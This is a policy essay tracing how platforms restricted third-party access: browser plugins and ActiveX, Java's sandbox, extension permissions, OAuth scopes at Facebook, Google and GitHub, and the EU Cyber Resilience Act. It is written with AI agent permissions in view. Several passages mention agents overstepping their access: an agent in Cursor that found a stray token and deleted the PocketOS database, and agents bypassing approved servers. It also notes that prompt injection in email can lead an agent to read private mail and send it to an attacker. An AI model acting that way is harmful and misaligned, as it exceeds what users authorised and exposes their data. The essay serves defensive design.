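Installed agents usually depend on servers elsewhere, so the boundary often falls within an integration. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) counts a remote service as part of the product if the product would lose one of its functions without it and the maker designed the service or had it built to its own specifications. This applies even if the service runs on rented cloud machines. The draft's example is a login portal that issues the tokens a product needs to operate.

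If the maker only licenses a finished service from someone else, the answer to the second question is no. The draft describes a banking app with a customer support chat developed and run by another company. The chat isn't part of the bank's product, but the bank has to investigate the provider and limit how the chat could affect the app, for instance by keeping it separate from core banking functions. By the same reasoning, the maker of an installed agent would have to consider the risks of a language model or hosted MCP server supplied by another company, but wouldn't be responsible for that service's compliance.

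This leaves out many of the companies that decide how narrow a permission can be. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent ran in Cursor, an installed editor of the kind the act covers, but the token that allowed the deletion came from Railway, a hosted service. From December 2027, an authority could ask the maker of an editor like Cursor why its agent could search unrelated files for credentials, but it couldn't use the act to make a standalone hosting service offer tokens that manage domains but can't delete data.

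Drift would probably have been outside as well, since companies used it as a hosted service on their websites. Orrick notes that even when a product is covered, the maker's internal systems, such as those used to build and release software, don't count as part of it. The Drift attackers started in Salesloft's GitHub account. A separate EU law, the NIS 2 directive, requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage security risks, but it regulates the organisation, not each product's default permissions. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products.

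Under the act, free software is a commercial product only if its maker earns money from it, for example by using it to sell another service. Donations don't count if the maker isn't seeking a profit, and financial support from a large company doesn't count by itself. OpenClaw, an open-source agent under a non-profit foundation with OpenAI's backing, could therefore avoid the duties of a manufacturer. The foundation might instead count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and faces no fines. A company that built OpenClaw into a paid product would be responsible for the whole product, including its default permissions.

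Agents also change more often than cameras do. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an update can count as a substantial modification if it alters data flows or adds externally reachable interfaces in ways the original risk assessment didn't foresee. An update that gave an installed agent access to payments might qualify. The agent's maker would then have to reassess the changed parts, even if the agent first went on sale before December 2027.

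## Browser plugins and the power of browser makers

The password laws had to change what many device makers did. With browsers, a few companies decided which outside code could run, and they took about twenty years to withdraw the broadest access themselves.

A plugin is a program that lets a browser do something it can't do alone, which in the 1990s included playing video. *Chromium Google Chrome to drop NPAPI plugin support* (Hawdon, 2014) traces the main plugin interface, NPAPI, to Netscape Navigator 2.0 in the mid-1990s. Microsoft's rival technology, ActiveX, let a web page download a program and run it in Internet Explorer. Both gave the added code all the user's rights on the computer, so a video player could also read or delete the user's files.

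### What a signature told the user

Microsoft's main safeguard for ActiveX was a digital signature. According to "How Does Java Security Stack Up?", a 1999 chapter by Gary McGraw and Edward Felten in *Securing Java*, the browser used a certificate to establish who had signed a control, then confirmed that nobody had changed the code since. Neither step covered what the code did. *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (Hopwood, 1997) states that controls "either have full permissions or do not run at all", so nothing limited a control once the user had accepted it.

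Controls from honest authors could also be dangerous. Hopwood describes IntraApp, a signed control that Microsoft displayed in its online gallery for several months. It showed icons on a web page and ran a program when the user clicked "Run". The web page supplied the list of programs, so an attacker could use a harmless-looking icon to get the user to run the attacker's program. The signature was genuine and the control worked as its author intended. Like prompt injection, this is a confused deputy problem.

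According to the 1996 magazine column *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges*, Microsoft said that if a control caused damage, the victim could sue its author. The column added that the victim would first have to find the guilty party.

### The Java sandbox

Java applets, small programs that also ran inside web pages, had limits from the start. In *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets*, Oracle's Race (2025) explains that an applet could not access anything on the user's machine without permission. It could open network connections only to the server it came from, and it had to ask the user before printing.

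Developers disliked these limits. Hallam-Baker (1996) complained on a mailing list that the sandbox was all or nothing and protected users by giving applets access to nothing important. Sun Microsystems, which then owned Java, soon loosened the sandbox. According to Tech Monitor, version 1.1 of the Java development kit let an applet signed by a trusted party run with the same full rights as a local program. This gave signed applets the same weakness as ActiveX.

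In 1997, Netscape's Communicator browser came closer to MCP's step-up authorization by letting an applet ask for a further right when it needed one. Hopwood saw this as an advantage over fixed lists of permissions, which people write more loosely than necessary because a missing right forces them to edit the list and start the operation again. But the first version offered only coarse rights, even though Netscape had designed the system for fine-grained ones.

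The sandbox probably reduced Java's adoption, since it ruled out many useful programs, but it is hard to tell by how much. TFiR reports that applets didn't stay relevant after their early hype and that Java succeeded on servers instead. ActiveX had no such limits, but it didn't become the common way to run programs on the web either, partly because its controls worked only on Windows.

Attackers could also get past the sandbox. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, by Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, collected 87 public attacks on Java and confirmed 61 distinct ones that worked. The sandbox depended on more than a dozen separate mechanisms, and a flaw in one could defeat the rest. Patches often fixed one flaw but left the underlying weakness. Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes behind the study, says Java was the leading route for cybercriminals in 2013 and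 2014.

A collection of successful attacks can't show how many others Java's sandbox stopped. The sandbox also protected users from honest mistakes, because a buggy applet usually couldn't damage files outside it. Limits on an agent's access likewise need maintenance for as long as people rely on them, and simple limits are easier to maintain. A token that can't delete mail, for example, involves far fewer mechanisms than Java's sandbox did.

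### Microsoft's change of priorities

In 2001, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft products. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) says they led some customers to reconsider using its web server. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent all employees a memo, reproduced in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He wrote that Microsoft had attracted users by adding features and making its platform "richly extensible", but that now, when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". Microsoft already dominated the desktop by then, so the memo fits Anderson's prediction that platforms court developers first.

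Microsoft initially planned to stop work on new operating system software for one month and train 7,000 programmers, according to Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002). But *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reported that by July, more than 8,500 engineers had spent two months reviewing Windows code and the effort had cost over $100 million.

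ActiveX's defaults changed in August 2004 with Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update. Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Part 5*, of Microsoft's guide to the update, list the main changes:

- Internet Explorer blocked controls with a missing or invalid signature by default.
- Users could see their add-ons in one list, switch any of them off, and permanently block a publisher.
- A company's administrator could forbid every add-on that was not on an approved list.

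Some websites had to change their code. Microsoft published instructions in July, and Small Business Computing's *Network Security Fix Breaks Some Websites* (2004) warned that sites with ActiveX controls would have problems. Microsoft went ahead with the change, unlike OpenClaw's developers in March 2026. It had told developers in advance, and users could still install a blocked control through a new bar at the top of the page. A signed control that the user accepted still received full rights.

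### How browsers dropped plugins

Apple never allowed Adobe's Flash, then the usual plugin for web video and games, on the iPhone. Steve Jobs defended the decision in an open letter on 29 April 2010. According to MacRumors' *Steve Jobs Posts 'Thoughts on Flash' Open Letter* (2010), he cited Flash's poor security record and its crashes. Adobe had argued that 75% of web video used Flash, and Jobs replied that almost all of it was also available in a newer format. He also complained about battery life and touch control. According to MIT Technology Review's *Steve Jobs Unleashes Harsh Criticism of Flash* (2010), supporters of new web standards already thought that HTML5, which lets a page play video without a plugin, could replace Flash.

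On desktop computers, browser makers first tried click-to-play, which keeps a plugin off until the user clicks it. This prevents a malicious page from starting a plugin silently, but the page can still persuade the user to click.

Google went further in September 2013, when Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) announced that Chrome would remove the interface, which it called a leading cause of "hangs, crashes, security incidents, and code complexity". Google found that only six NPAPI plugins had been used by more than 5% of Chrome users in the previous month. Microsoft's Silverlight was the most used, at 15%. Java had 8.9%, although Chrome already blocked it by default, which suggests that many people overrode the block.

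The removal went in steps:

1. From the day of the announcement, Google's store accepted no new extensions that contained NPAPI plugins.
2. From January 2014, Chrome was to block NPAPI plugins by default, with temporary exceptions for the most popular ones that it did not already block for security reasons.
3. In July 2014, Chrome made the block harder to bypass.
4. In September 2015, Chrome removed NPAPI permanently, according to the blog post *The feature that made Java famous was already dead*. Google had expected to finish before the end of 2014.

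According to the same post, Firefox removed every NPAPI plugin except Flash in 2017. Chrome had also kept Flash, in a built-in version that used a different interface. Adobe stopped supporting Flash on 31 December 2020 and began blocking Flash content the following month.

| Date | Change | What still ran |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Internet Explorer blocks unsigned ActiveX controls by default | Signed controls, with full rights |
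| January 2014 | Chrome starts to block most NPAPI plugins by default | Popular plugins, temporarily |
| September 2015 | Chrome removes NPAPI | Built-in Flash |
| 2017 | Firefox removes NPAPI plugins | Flash |
| December 2020 | Adobe ends support for Flash | ActiveX in Internet Explorer |

### Why browser makers acted when they did

Attacks alone were slow to change browser defaults. By 1997, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had demonstrated an ActiveX control that looked for the accounting program Quicken and added an entry to its outgoing payments. Microsoft changed the default seven years later.

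Competition meant that attacks could lose Microsoft customers. In June 2004, criminals used an ActiveX control, along with other flaws in Internet Explorer, to install software that stole financial data, according to the US government alert *Internet Explorer Update to Disable ADODB.Stream ActiveX Control*. Naraine (2004) reported in *US-CERT* that the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, then suggested using a different browser. Microsoft had already invested heavily in safer browsing, so this attack didn't start the work on Service Pack 2, but it showed customers why they might switch and that they had alternatives. Competition can therefore favour tighter access if the harm is visible and switching is easy.

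Crashes may have pushed browser makers to restrict plugins as much as attacks did. Andersen and Abella explain that Windows error reports had shown add-ons to be a major cause of instability in Internet Explorer, and Google and Jobs both complained of crashes. Users tend to blame the browser when a plugin crashes it, which gives the browser maker a reason to restrict plugins. Excess permissions don't make an agent crash, so its platform lacks this motive to remove them.

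With HTML5, users lost less when a browser refused a plugin. Apple's refusal to allow Flash on the iPhone probably sped up the move to HTML5, because websites that wanted iPhone visitors had to offer video without Flash, and the same pages then worked without a plugin on desktops. Google cited the absence of NPAPI on mobile devices as one reason to think the web was ready to do without it.

Browser makers responded to these pressures with a rule, which they could enforce because they controlled the browser. A careful plugin developer who gave up access alone would have lost users to less careful ones, but Chrome's removal applied to every NPAPI plugin at once. In the earlier example of launch timing, a platform lost far less by waiting when its rivals had to wait too, and a gatekeeper can impose the same restriction on every developer who depends on it.

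### Permissions for browser extensions

Browser extensions, such as ad blockers and password managers, had the same problem as plugins. In Firefox, they ran with the user's full rights. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 22 of them (88%) needed less than full rights. It also found that 76% used unnecessarily powerful browser functions, which made their access harder to restrict. For instance, an extension might need only to save one setting but do it through a function that can write any file.

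Chrome had launched its own extension system in 2009 with narrower access. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) describes three protections. Permissions limit which websites and browser functions an extension can use. Privilege separation divides an extension into parts with different rights and gives few to the part exposed to web pages. Isolation keeps an extension's code apart from the page's code. In *Academic paper on Chromium extensions*, Boodman (2010) explains that the two sets of code can change the same page but can't pass each other direct references to their own objects, which prevents either from accidentally giving the other its rights.

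The permission system made extensions safer, but many still had vulnerabilities. The presentation *Protecting Sensitive Data in Web Browsers with ScriptPolice* cites a review by Carlini and colleagues that found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of 100 Chrome extensions. Permissions limit an attacker who exploits one of these flaws to what the extension could already reach.

Developers can still ask for too much. In *Verified Security for Browser Extensions*, Livshits, Guha and Fredrikson (2010) surveyed extensions in browsers with permission limits and found many with more access than they needed. Some of the excess comes from the task itself. An ad blocker has to change almost every page the user visits, so its permission also covers the user's bank's website.

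Chrome could start with permissions because it had no existing extensions to break, but Firefox had to change a system that extensions already relied on. Onarlioglu, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Sentinel* that studies still found many over-privileged Firefox extensions five years after Barth and colleagues' paper. Mozilla dropped the old system in November 2017, and extensions that their developers had not rewritten stopped working. Services that have not yet opened themselves to agents can start with permissions as Chrome did, but GitHub, like Firefox, has existing integrations that rely on an older system, its classic tokens.

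### South Korea's mandate

In South Korea, government security rules kept ActiveX in use. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) traces the problem to the 1990s, when the United States restricted the strength of encryption in exported browsers. South Korea responded with its own encryption method, SEED, and a national system of digital certificates. Browsers supported neither, so banks added support through plugins, which they built with ActiveX because most customers used Internet Explorer.

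Each new rule increased the dependence. The Korean government made certificates compulsory for online banking in 2002. Yun, Jeong and colleagues recount in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that it also required security programs from 2006, after a thief used a keystroke-recording program to steal from a bank customer. By 2011, banks made customers install plugins for encryption, virus scanning, a firewall and keystroke protection. More than 90% of Koreans used Internet Explorer because their banks' websites didn't work in any other browser.

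Kim and colleagues judged that all this improved security modestly at best. The firewall, for example, ran only during a banking session, so malicious software could send out stolen data after the customer logged off. Of 80 survey participants who had used both Korean and foreign online banking, 70% preferred the foreign service. The volunteers were younger and better educated than most customers, so the figure may not hold for the whole country. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean service, 14 said they did so mainly because it felt more secure.

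In 2010, the South Korean government began to allow other methods, and an official quoted by The Korea Times (2010) warned that the same problems would return if the government again told companies which technology to use. In 2014, foreign fans of a television drama tried to buy its heroine's coat online but gave up because of ActiveX and the certificates, according to Asia Business Daily. The government ended the legal duty to install the programs in 2015, but almost all financial companies kept requiring them.

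Microsoft's new browser, Edge, didn't support ActiveX, so vendors rebuilt the programs to run on the user's computer outside the browser. A bank's web page sends requests to these programs, which can read files and use devices that the browser wouldn't let the page access. Yun and colleagues found 19 vulnerabilities in such programs, some of which let an attacker record keystrokes or run code. The vendors have since fixed them. In a survey of 400 people, 97% of those who used online banking had installed the software, and 59% of all participants didn't understand what it did. An inspection of 48 people's computers found an average of nine such programs per computer.

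Kim and colleagues concluded that a regulator should require an outcome, such as customers not losing money to fraud, and let banks choose the method. The same reasoning applies to agents. A law that copied MCP's authorization rules in 2025 could have made automatic client registration a standard part of compliance, but the protocol's maintainers deprecated that feature in July 2026.

### What an agent platform could refuse

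A company with a popular agent product could do what Google did with NPAPI. It could announce that from a certain date its agent will connect only to MCP servers that require a login, list the scopes each tool needs and issue tokens that expire. It could first count each non-compliant server's users, then block those servers by default with temporary exceptions, and finally end the exceptions. Integrators would comply to keep their users, and none would lose them to a less careful competitor on the same platform.

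Such a rule would address fewer of the risks than Chrome's did. Google replaced plugins partly with web features that gave a page no access to the user's files. An agent that sends email, however, needs permission to do so, and refusing the connection would make it useless for that task. The platform can demand a narrower scope, but the mail service has to create it.

Users and developers can also bypass a gatekeeper, as South Korea's banks did when they moved their programs outside the browser. An agent that can run commands can bypass approved MCP servers by using a token it finds in a file, which is how the PocketOS database was lost. OpenClaw's code is open, so anyone could remove a restriction that its developers added. Gatekeeping would work best for consumer agents that run on the platform's own servers, where the platform controls every connection.

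### Security as a reason to exclude rivals

A company that can block unsafe code can also block a competitor's code by calling it unsafe. Jobs maintained that Apple's block on Flash was "based on technology issues" and had no business motive, according to AppleInsider's *Steve Jobs slams Adobe Flash as unfit for modern era*. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *Why Is Steve Jobs Flash-obsessed?*, thought Jobs was at least partly sincere but questioned his motives. Apple had a clear financial interest in blocking Flash because it takes a share of sales in its App Store. Jobs conceded that iPhones couldn't play Flash games and pointed to the more than 50,000 games and entertainment titles in that store.

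Apple also opposed tools that converted Flash programs into ordinary iPhone apps. Security concerns don't explain this well, because a converted app would have faced the same review and limits as any other. Apple dropped its restriction on these tools in September 2010 but never allowed Flash in the iPhone's browser. Both decisions hurt the same rival, but the security argument for blocking the plugin was much stronger than the one for blocking converted apps.

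Google's rule against NPAPI applied to two of its own plugins, Google Earth and Google Talk, as well as to Microsoft's Silverlight. But the alternatives it recommended to developers included Native Client and Chrome Apps, Google technologies that would have tied their work to Chrome.

Google and Microsoft have the same conflict with agents, since they sell agents as well as the mail and file storage that agents use. A platform's rule is easier to defend if it requires something any service can do, such as making tokens expire within an hour, and if the platform's own services have to comply by the same date. Outsiders could check both conditions if the platform published the rule and a list of the connections it had refused, with the reason for each. They can't check a rule that admits only "trusted partners", and such a rule could cut off a small integrator with narrow scopes in favor of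 a large one with broad scopes.

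## How OAuth access to online accounts grew and was cut back

Browser makers could restrict plugins because they controlled the program that ran them. Companies that hold people's mail, photos and code have similar power over the applications that connect through OAuth, because they define the scopes and issue the tokens. Facebook, Google and GitHub offered broad access for years before they tried to narrow it.

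### Why applications collect rights they don't use

Applications tend to gain access over time and rarely lose it, a pattern known as scope creep. It can start with the first request, because developers have a reason to ask for permissions they might need later.

In an invented example, a travel app with 1,000 users needs only their calendars, but has a 30% chance of later adding a feature that finds flight confirmations in their email. Asking for mail access at sign-up drives away 10 users worth $10 each, a loss of $100. If the developer instead asks when adding the feature, 40% of users ignore the request, and the app loses $2 for each of them. The expected loss from waiting is 30% × 400 × $2 = $240, so the developer asks for mail access at sign-up and may never use it.

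Services add to the excess access by bundling several rights into one permission, which keeps consent pages short. Until October 2026, a program that only created repositories on GitHub needed a permission that also let it delete them or transfer them to another owner. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that administrators might reject such apps, ban tokens with that permission, or have to accept the risk. It then added a permission that only lets a program create repositories.

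Apps also keep their access after people stop using them. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most services end an app's access only after the app has gone six months without accessing the user's data, and a few never end it. This rule catches inactive apps, but not an app that still checks a user's mailbox every night, years after the user stopped using the app. Where a service allows it, users can revoke access themselves, but they have to go through each service's settings separately. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) recommends that services review and revoke access automatically, both for whole apps and for single permissions.

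### How much excess access researchers have found

Li and colleagues examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for Workspace, its office software. They chose popular and obscure apps from every category, and stopped adding more when the last ten had added no new interface or type of data. Two researchers separately compared the data each app requested with what its description implied it needed, then settled their disagreements. Fifty of the 62 apps (81%) requested more data than they needed.

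The researchers couldn't see the apps' source code, so they may have missed needs that the descriptions don't mention. They checked 11 of the apps with tools that record what an app does. The sample also wasn't random, so 81% is not an estimate for all OAuth apps.

Some apps requested more access than they needed because Google offered no narrower option. Gmail has no scope limited to one kind of message, so a feature that looks for flight confirmations has to request access to all the user's mail. In other cases, the developer may have had a choice. Notability, a note-taking app, requested extensive write access to Google Drive, although it needed to change only certain folders or types of file. Google offers a Drive scope limited to files that the user creates or opens with the app.

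The apps also had access for longer than they needed it. Seven of the 62 needed data only once, at installation. Another 36 needed it only when the user did something, and 19 needed it on a schedule. In a wider search, fewer than 3% of apps needed access at unpredictable times. One example was a plugin that builds software whenever a collaborator submits code.

Other researchers have used methods that depend less on judgement. *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments* (2021) describes a tool that visits websites, clicks their Google, Facebook, Apple or LinkedIn login buttons, and records the scopes in each request. The tool can cover many sites, but it can't show which of the requested scopes a site needs.

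*Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) measured what tokens allow. IFTTT connects people's online accounts through simple rules, such as saving every email attachment to a cloud folder. The researchers obtained tokens with the same scopes as IFTTT's and tried them on every operation they could find in each service's interface. They had to do this because many services didn't document which operations a scope permits. Integrators who want the narrowest scope at such a service would have to run the same tests.

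Narrower requests can benefit developers too. In a test by Li and colleagues with 100 people, participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse narrow requests than conventional ones. The narrow requests came from the researchers' own system, and approving a request in a survey carries no risk. But if the effect holds in practice, developers lose users when a service offers only broad scopes.

### How Facebook opened and closed its friends' data

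In April 2010, Facebook launched the Graph API, which let outside apps read its data. If a user approved an app, the app could also request information about that user's friends, such as their interests and locations. The friends saw no consent page. They could opt out in their settings, but the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that many didn't because they didn't know about the sharing (FTC (2019)).

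This openness made it easy to build games and other apps that friends could use together, which gave people more reasons to join Facebook and stay. Facebook had about 400 million users when it launched the interface and about 1.3 billion four years later, though it would have grown without outside apps too. In a 2012 email that the UK Parliament later published, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open access was good for Facebook only if apps also sent content back to it.

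In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it let existing apps continue for another year. It also began to review apps that requested more than a basic profile, an email address and a list of friends who used the same app. According to the FTC, some developers kept their access to friends' data until at least June 2018. Access to friends' data lasted about five years for most apps and more than eight for a few.

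The best-known misuse took place under the old rules. A researcher built a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed, and passed the data it collected to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *Facebook's $5B FTC penalty after Cambridge Analytica* puts the number affected at up to 87 million, or about 320 for each person who installed the app. Newspapers revealed the scale in March 2018. By then, the restriction had stopped most new apps from doing the same, but it had no effect on data that had already left Facebook.

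In July 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, equal to about 33 days of the company's 2018 revenue, which the FTC put at $55.8 billion. The US Department of Justice alleged in its complaint that Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order by misleading users about how much of their information developers could access. Because the case was largely about deception, a company that had described the same access honestly would have been harder to penalise.

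The 2019 order also dealt with access. According to the law firm Hunton, Facebook must remove developers who don't certify that they follow its policies or can't justify their need for specific data. An assessor approved by the FTC must examine the privacy programme every two years for 20 years, gathering facts independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say. This avoids part of the problem Anderson found with evaluators chosen by vendors, but Facebook still makes the first decision about whether a developer's need is genuine.

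Neither the scandal nor the new order can explain why Facebook closed most of the access, because they came four and five years later. The 2012 order may have contributed, although Facebook left friends' data open for well over a year after it. Facebook said users wanted more control over what their friends shared. It also needed outside developers less by 2014, and the 2012 email shows it was already questioning what it gained from them. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

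The scandal probably did more to change the access that apps still had. In spring 2018, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to the data of anyone who had not used them for three months. The remaining exceptions for friends' data began to end around the same time.

### Google's limits on Gmail

On 3 May 2017, a worm spread through Gmail without stealing any passwords:

1. The victim received an email, apparently from someone they knew, with a link to a shared document.
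2. The link led to Google's genuine consent page, where an outside app named "Google Docs" requested permission to read, send and delete email and to manage contacts.
3. If the victim approved, the app sent the same email to the victim's contacts.

Google stopped the worm within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could still be close to a million people. Two months later, Google added a warning page for apps it had not reviewed. In July 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that employees at some app companies had read users' emails.

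Google announced stricter rules that October and began to apply them in January 2019. Only apps that directly improved email, such as mail programs and backup services, could now request broad access to consumers' Gmail. An app that could move the data to its developer's servers also had to pass an outside security assessment, which Google expected to cost the developer $15,000 to $75,000 or more.

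The requirements still apply in 2026, with three levels of review. Nango, which sells software for building integrations, gives these examples:

| Google's category | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | The user's email address; Drive files used with the app | Optional |
| Sensitive | Sending Gmail; most Calendar scopes | Google verifies the app |
| Restricted | Reading Gmail; most Drive scopes | Google verifies the app, and an outside assessor tests its security |

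In *Restricted scope verification*, Google asks developers to explain why a narrower scope wouldn't be enough and to submit a video of the app using the data. Apps that can access data from or through a third-party server also need an outside assessment, which developers have to repeat every year. The whole process can take several weeks.

### What the review costs small developers

Even established services gave up features. In March 2019, IFTTT removed every rule that started with an incoming Gmail message, because keeping those rules would have required major changes to its systems. IFTTT could still send mail for its users.

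The first round of enforcement was uneven. *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit* (2020), a diary kept by the small mail company GMass, reported in January 2020 that a tool called Wordzen had skipped the assessment and still had full access to users' mailboxes.

Assessments have since become much cheaper for some apps. Temple (2026), in *CASA Assessment*, a post on a developers' forum, expected to pay at least $675 for each of two small apps, less than a twentieth of the lowest price in 2018. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, the level of testing depends on an app's number of users, its scopes and other risks, and an app that reaches the top level has to stay there in later years. Certificates a developer already holds can reduce the number of checks.

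A fee gives developers a reason not to request rights early. If the travel app's developer has to pay $675 for mail access, asking for it at sign-up costs $775 in total. Waiting costs $240 plus a 30% chance of paying the fee later, for an expected total of about $443, so the developer waits. But with 10,000 users, asking early costs $1,675 and waiting about $2,603, so the developer asks for everything at once. A fixed fee therefore discourages scope creep mainly in small apps, even though excess access in a large app exposes more people.

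Delay can hurt a small company more than the fee does. One developer wrote in *Never Received CASA Assessment Email* that they had met every other requirement but were still waiting for the assessment instructions after more than two months. Until an app passes, Google limits it to 100 users and shows them a warning, according to Inbox Dog's *Passing Google's CASA Tier 2 Audit for Gmail OAuth*. A start-up said in *How should an early-stage Gmail client choose OAuth flow to pass verification* that it couldn't learn enough or earn early revenue from users it had to add by hand.

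These are individual complaints, and few people write to a forum about a review that went smoothly. They also show that the rules influence design. The start-up was considering not routing mail through its own server, partly because it might have to pay for an assessment if it did. Without that server, it would have no central store of tokens for attackers to steal, as they did at Drift. Someone replying to Temple pointed out that developers can often use sensitive scopes instead of restricted ones, which is the result Google wanted.

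### Agents that read Gmail

A company that hosts an agent for the public and lets it read Gmail must pass both the review and the yearly assessment. The closest category in Google's instructions is the "task automation platform", whose developer must show on video how users create several workflows and where the data goes. An agent installed on the user's computer would probably need the assessment too if it sends message text to a language model on a company's servers.

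Google makes an exception for personal use. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home can register a project with Google, click past the warning about unverified apps and give the agent access to the whole mailbox. Google also exempts apps that an organisation builds for its own staff, although an administrator may have to approve them. The rules therefore cover large hosted products much better than agents that people set up themselves.

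The assessor checks that the app can handle data securely and delete it on request, but passing the assessment doesn't narrow an agent's permissions. An agent on a secure server can still follow instructions planted in an email, or delete an inbox because it misunderstood the user. Google tells developers to request the least access their features need, but for a general assistant that rule is as loose as the EU's "intended purpose" test.

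The review categories don't fit prompt injection well either. Google treats permission to send mail as less risky than permission to read it, which makes sense for an app that has only one of the two. If an agent has both, a prompt injection can get it to read a private message and send it to an attacker.

### GitHub's two kinds of token

GitHub added narrow tokens alongside the broad ones and left it to developers to switch. It introduced these fine-grained tokens in October 2022 with more than 50 permissions, but an organisation had to opt in before anyone could use them there. GitHub made them available to organisations by default in March 2025, 29 months later. According to GitHub (2025), many organisations had hesitated to rely on a preview feature that might change.

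By that time, millions of users had made tens of billions of requests with the new tokens. There is no matching figure for classic tokens to show how far use had shifted, but data stolen in November 2025 gives a rough idea. That month, malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages and collected credentials from developers' machines and build servers. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, identified 104 working fine-grained tokens in the stolen data and 581 other personal access tokens. If the others were all classic, fine-grained tokens made up 15% of the total, three years after their introduction.

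The true share is probably higher, because developers usually give fine-grained tokens an expiry date, so more of them would have stopped working before GitGuardian tested them. The infected machines also weren't a random sample of GitHub's users.

Old tokens persist partly because fine-grained ones still can't do every task. GitHub automatically removes personal tokens only after a year without use, so a script that runs every night can keep a classic token valid indefinitely. Replacing that token requires finding every program that depends on it, and missing one may break a product.

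People put off this work even after a credential leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracked valid credentials of all kinds the company had found in public code. Four years later, 64% of those from 2022 still worked, compared with 77% of those from 2025. Most owners who replace a leaked credential seem to do it early, while the rest leave it working for years. The owner of a broad token that hasn't leaked has even less reason to act.

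Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was stricter with Azure DevOps, its other service for storing and building code. Some Azure DevOps tokens worked in every organisation the user belonged to. Microsoft blocked new tokens of this kind from 15 March 2026 and scheduled existing ones to stop working on 1 December. Customers could replace them with tokens limited to one organisation. Retiring classic tokens would be harder for GitHub, because outside contributors to open-source projects still depend on them.

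GitHub has been removing such obstacles. In October 2026, it let companies use GitHub Apps for more of the administrative work that had required classic tokens (GitHub, 2026). It has also stopped requiring personal tokens for its own agent workflows, which can now use a token created for a single run.

On 4 December 2026, GitHub announced that new apps would lose the option of permanent user tokens. Apps registered from 5 January 2027 will get only tokens that expire after eight hours, as oaoage's *GitHub* (2026) reports. Apps can still renew their tokens automatically, and tokens issued earlier are exempt. The change shortens the life of a stolen token but does not reduce what the app can access.

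### Why access narrowed when it did

| Service | Main change | Broad access that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Friends' data closed to new apps in April 2014 and most existing apps a year later | Certain developers, until at least June 2018 |
| Google | Gmail scopes restricted from January 2019 | Approved apps, personal projects and organisations' internal apps |
| GitHub | Narrow tokens offered from October 2022 | Classic tokens, which still work |

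All three companies could have narrowed access earlier without developers' agreement, because an app can't read an account without a valid token. Facebook's timing fits the idea that a service closes access once it no longer needs openness to grow. Gmail also had more than a billion users by 2016 and could lose some apps without much harm, but the worm and the newspaper reports gave Google separate reasons to act.

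GitHub fits this account less well, since it is long established and has withdrawn little access. This may be because its customers are developers, who would leave if it broke their scripts. Facebook and Google earned most of their money from advertising, so losing a quiz or a small mail app cost them little. Three cases can't prove this explanation, but they suggest that a service that wants agent developers as customers will be slow to withdraw broad tokens.

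### The competition objection

Companies that control access to accounts can use that power against rivals, as browser makers could. In January 2013, Twitter launched Vine, a video app that let users find their Facebook friends. Facebook cut off that access the same day with Zuckerberg's approval, according to emails that the UK Parliament published. Facebook didn't close friends' data to apps in general until more than a year later, so privacy concerns don't explain the decision well.

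The objection is a good reason to watch how a company applies its rules, but not to leave access broad. Most of the people in the Cambridge Analytica data had never approved the app, and competition between apps would not have protected them. Facebook could also have ended every developer's access to friends' data on the same day, with no private exceptions.

Wellybox, one of the apps in Li and colleagues' study, needs only the receipts in a user's mail. Gmail has no scope for receipts, so a small developer building a similar app has to request access to far more mail than the app needs, then pay for an assessment of that broad access. Google designed both the scope and the review, and the developer can't change either.

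Apps' needs vary too much for Google to build a scope for each one. Li and colleagues propose a program on the user's own device that fetches the mail, picks out the receipts and sends only those to the app. In their test, 18 students acting as developers finished programming tasks in 9.1 minutes with this system, versus 18.0 minutes with the ordinary interfaces. The program still holds the broad token, so users have to trust it. Companies that profit from extra data also have little reason to adopt it.

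Google could also pay for small apps' assessments. At the price Temple expected, $675 per app each year, assessing 10,000 apps would cost $6.75 million a year. That total is small for Google, but the price per app is an obstacle for developers who don't yet know whether anyone will pay for their app.

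## What happens when liability moves

Google charges developers for a review before anything has gone wrong, whereas liability makes a company pay after a loss. In the earlier model, liability raises λ, the share of losses that the company bears. The effect is clearest in payments, because banks measure fraud in money and the rules about who pays for it changed on known dates.

### Cash machines and the burden of proof

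When a customer in the United States denied making a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. Anderson contrasts this with Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. US banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security than European banks.

Anderson and Moore attribute Britain's record to moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears the consequences. British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became careless.

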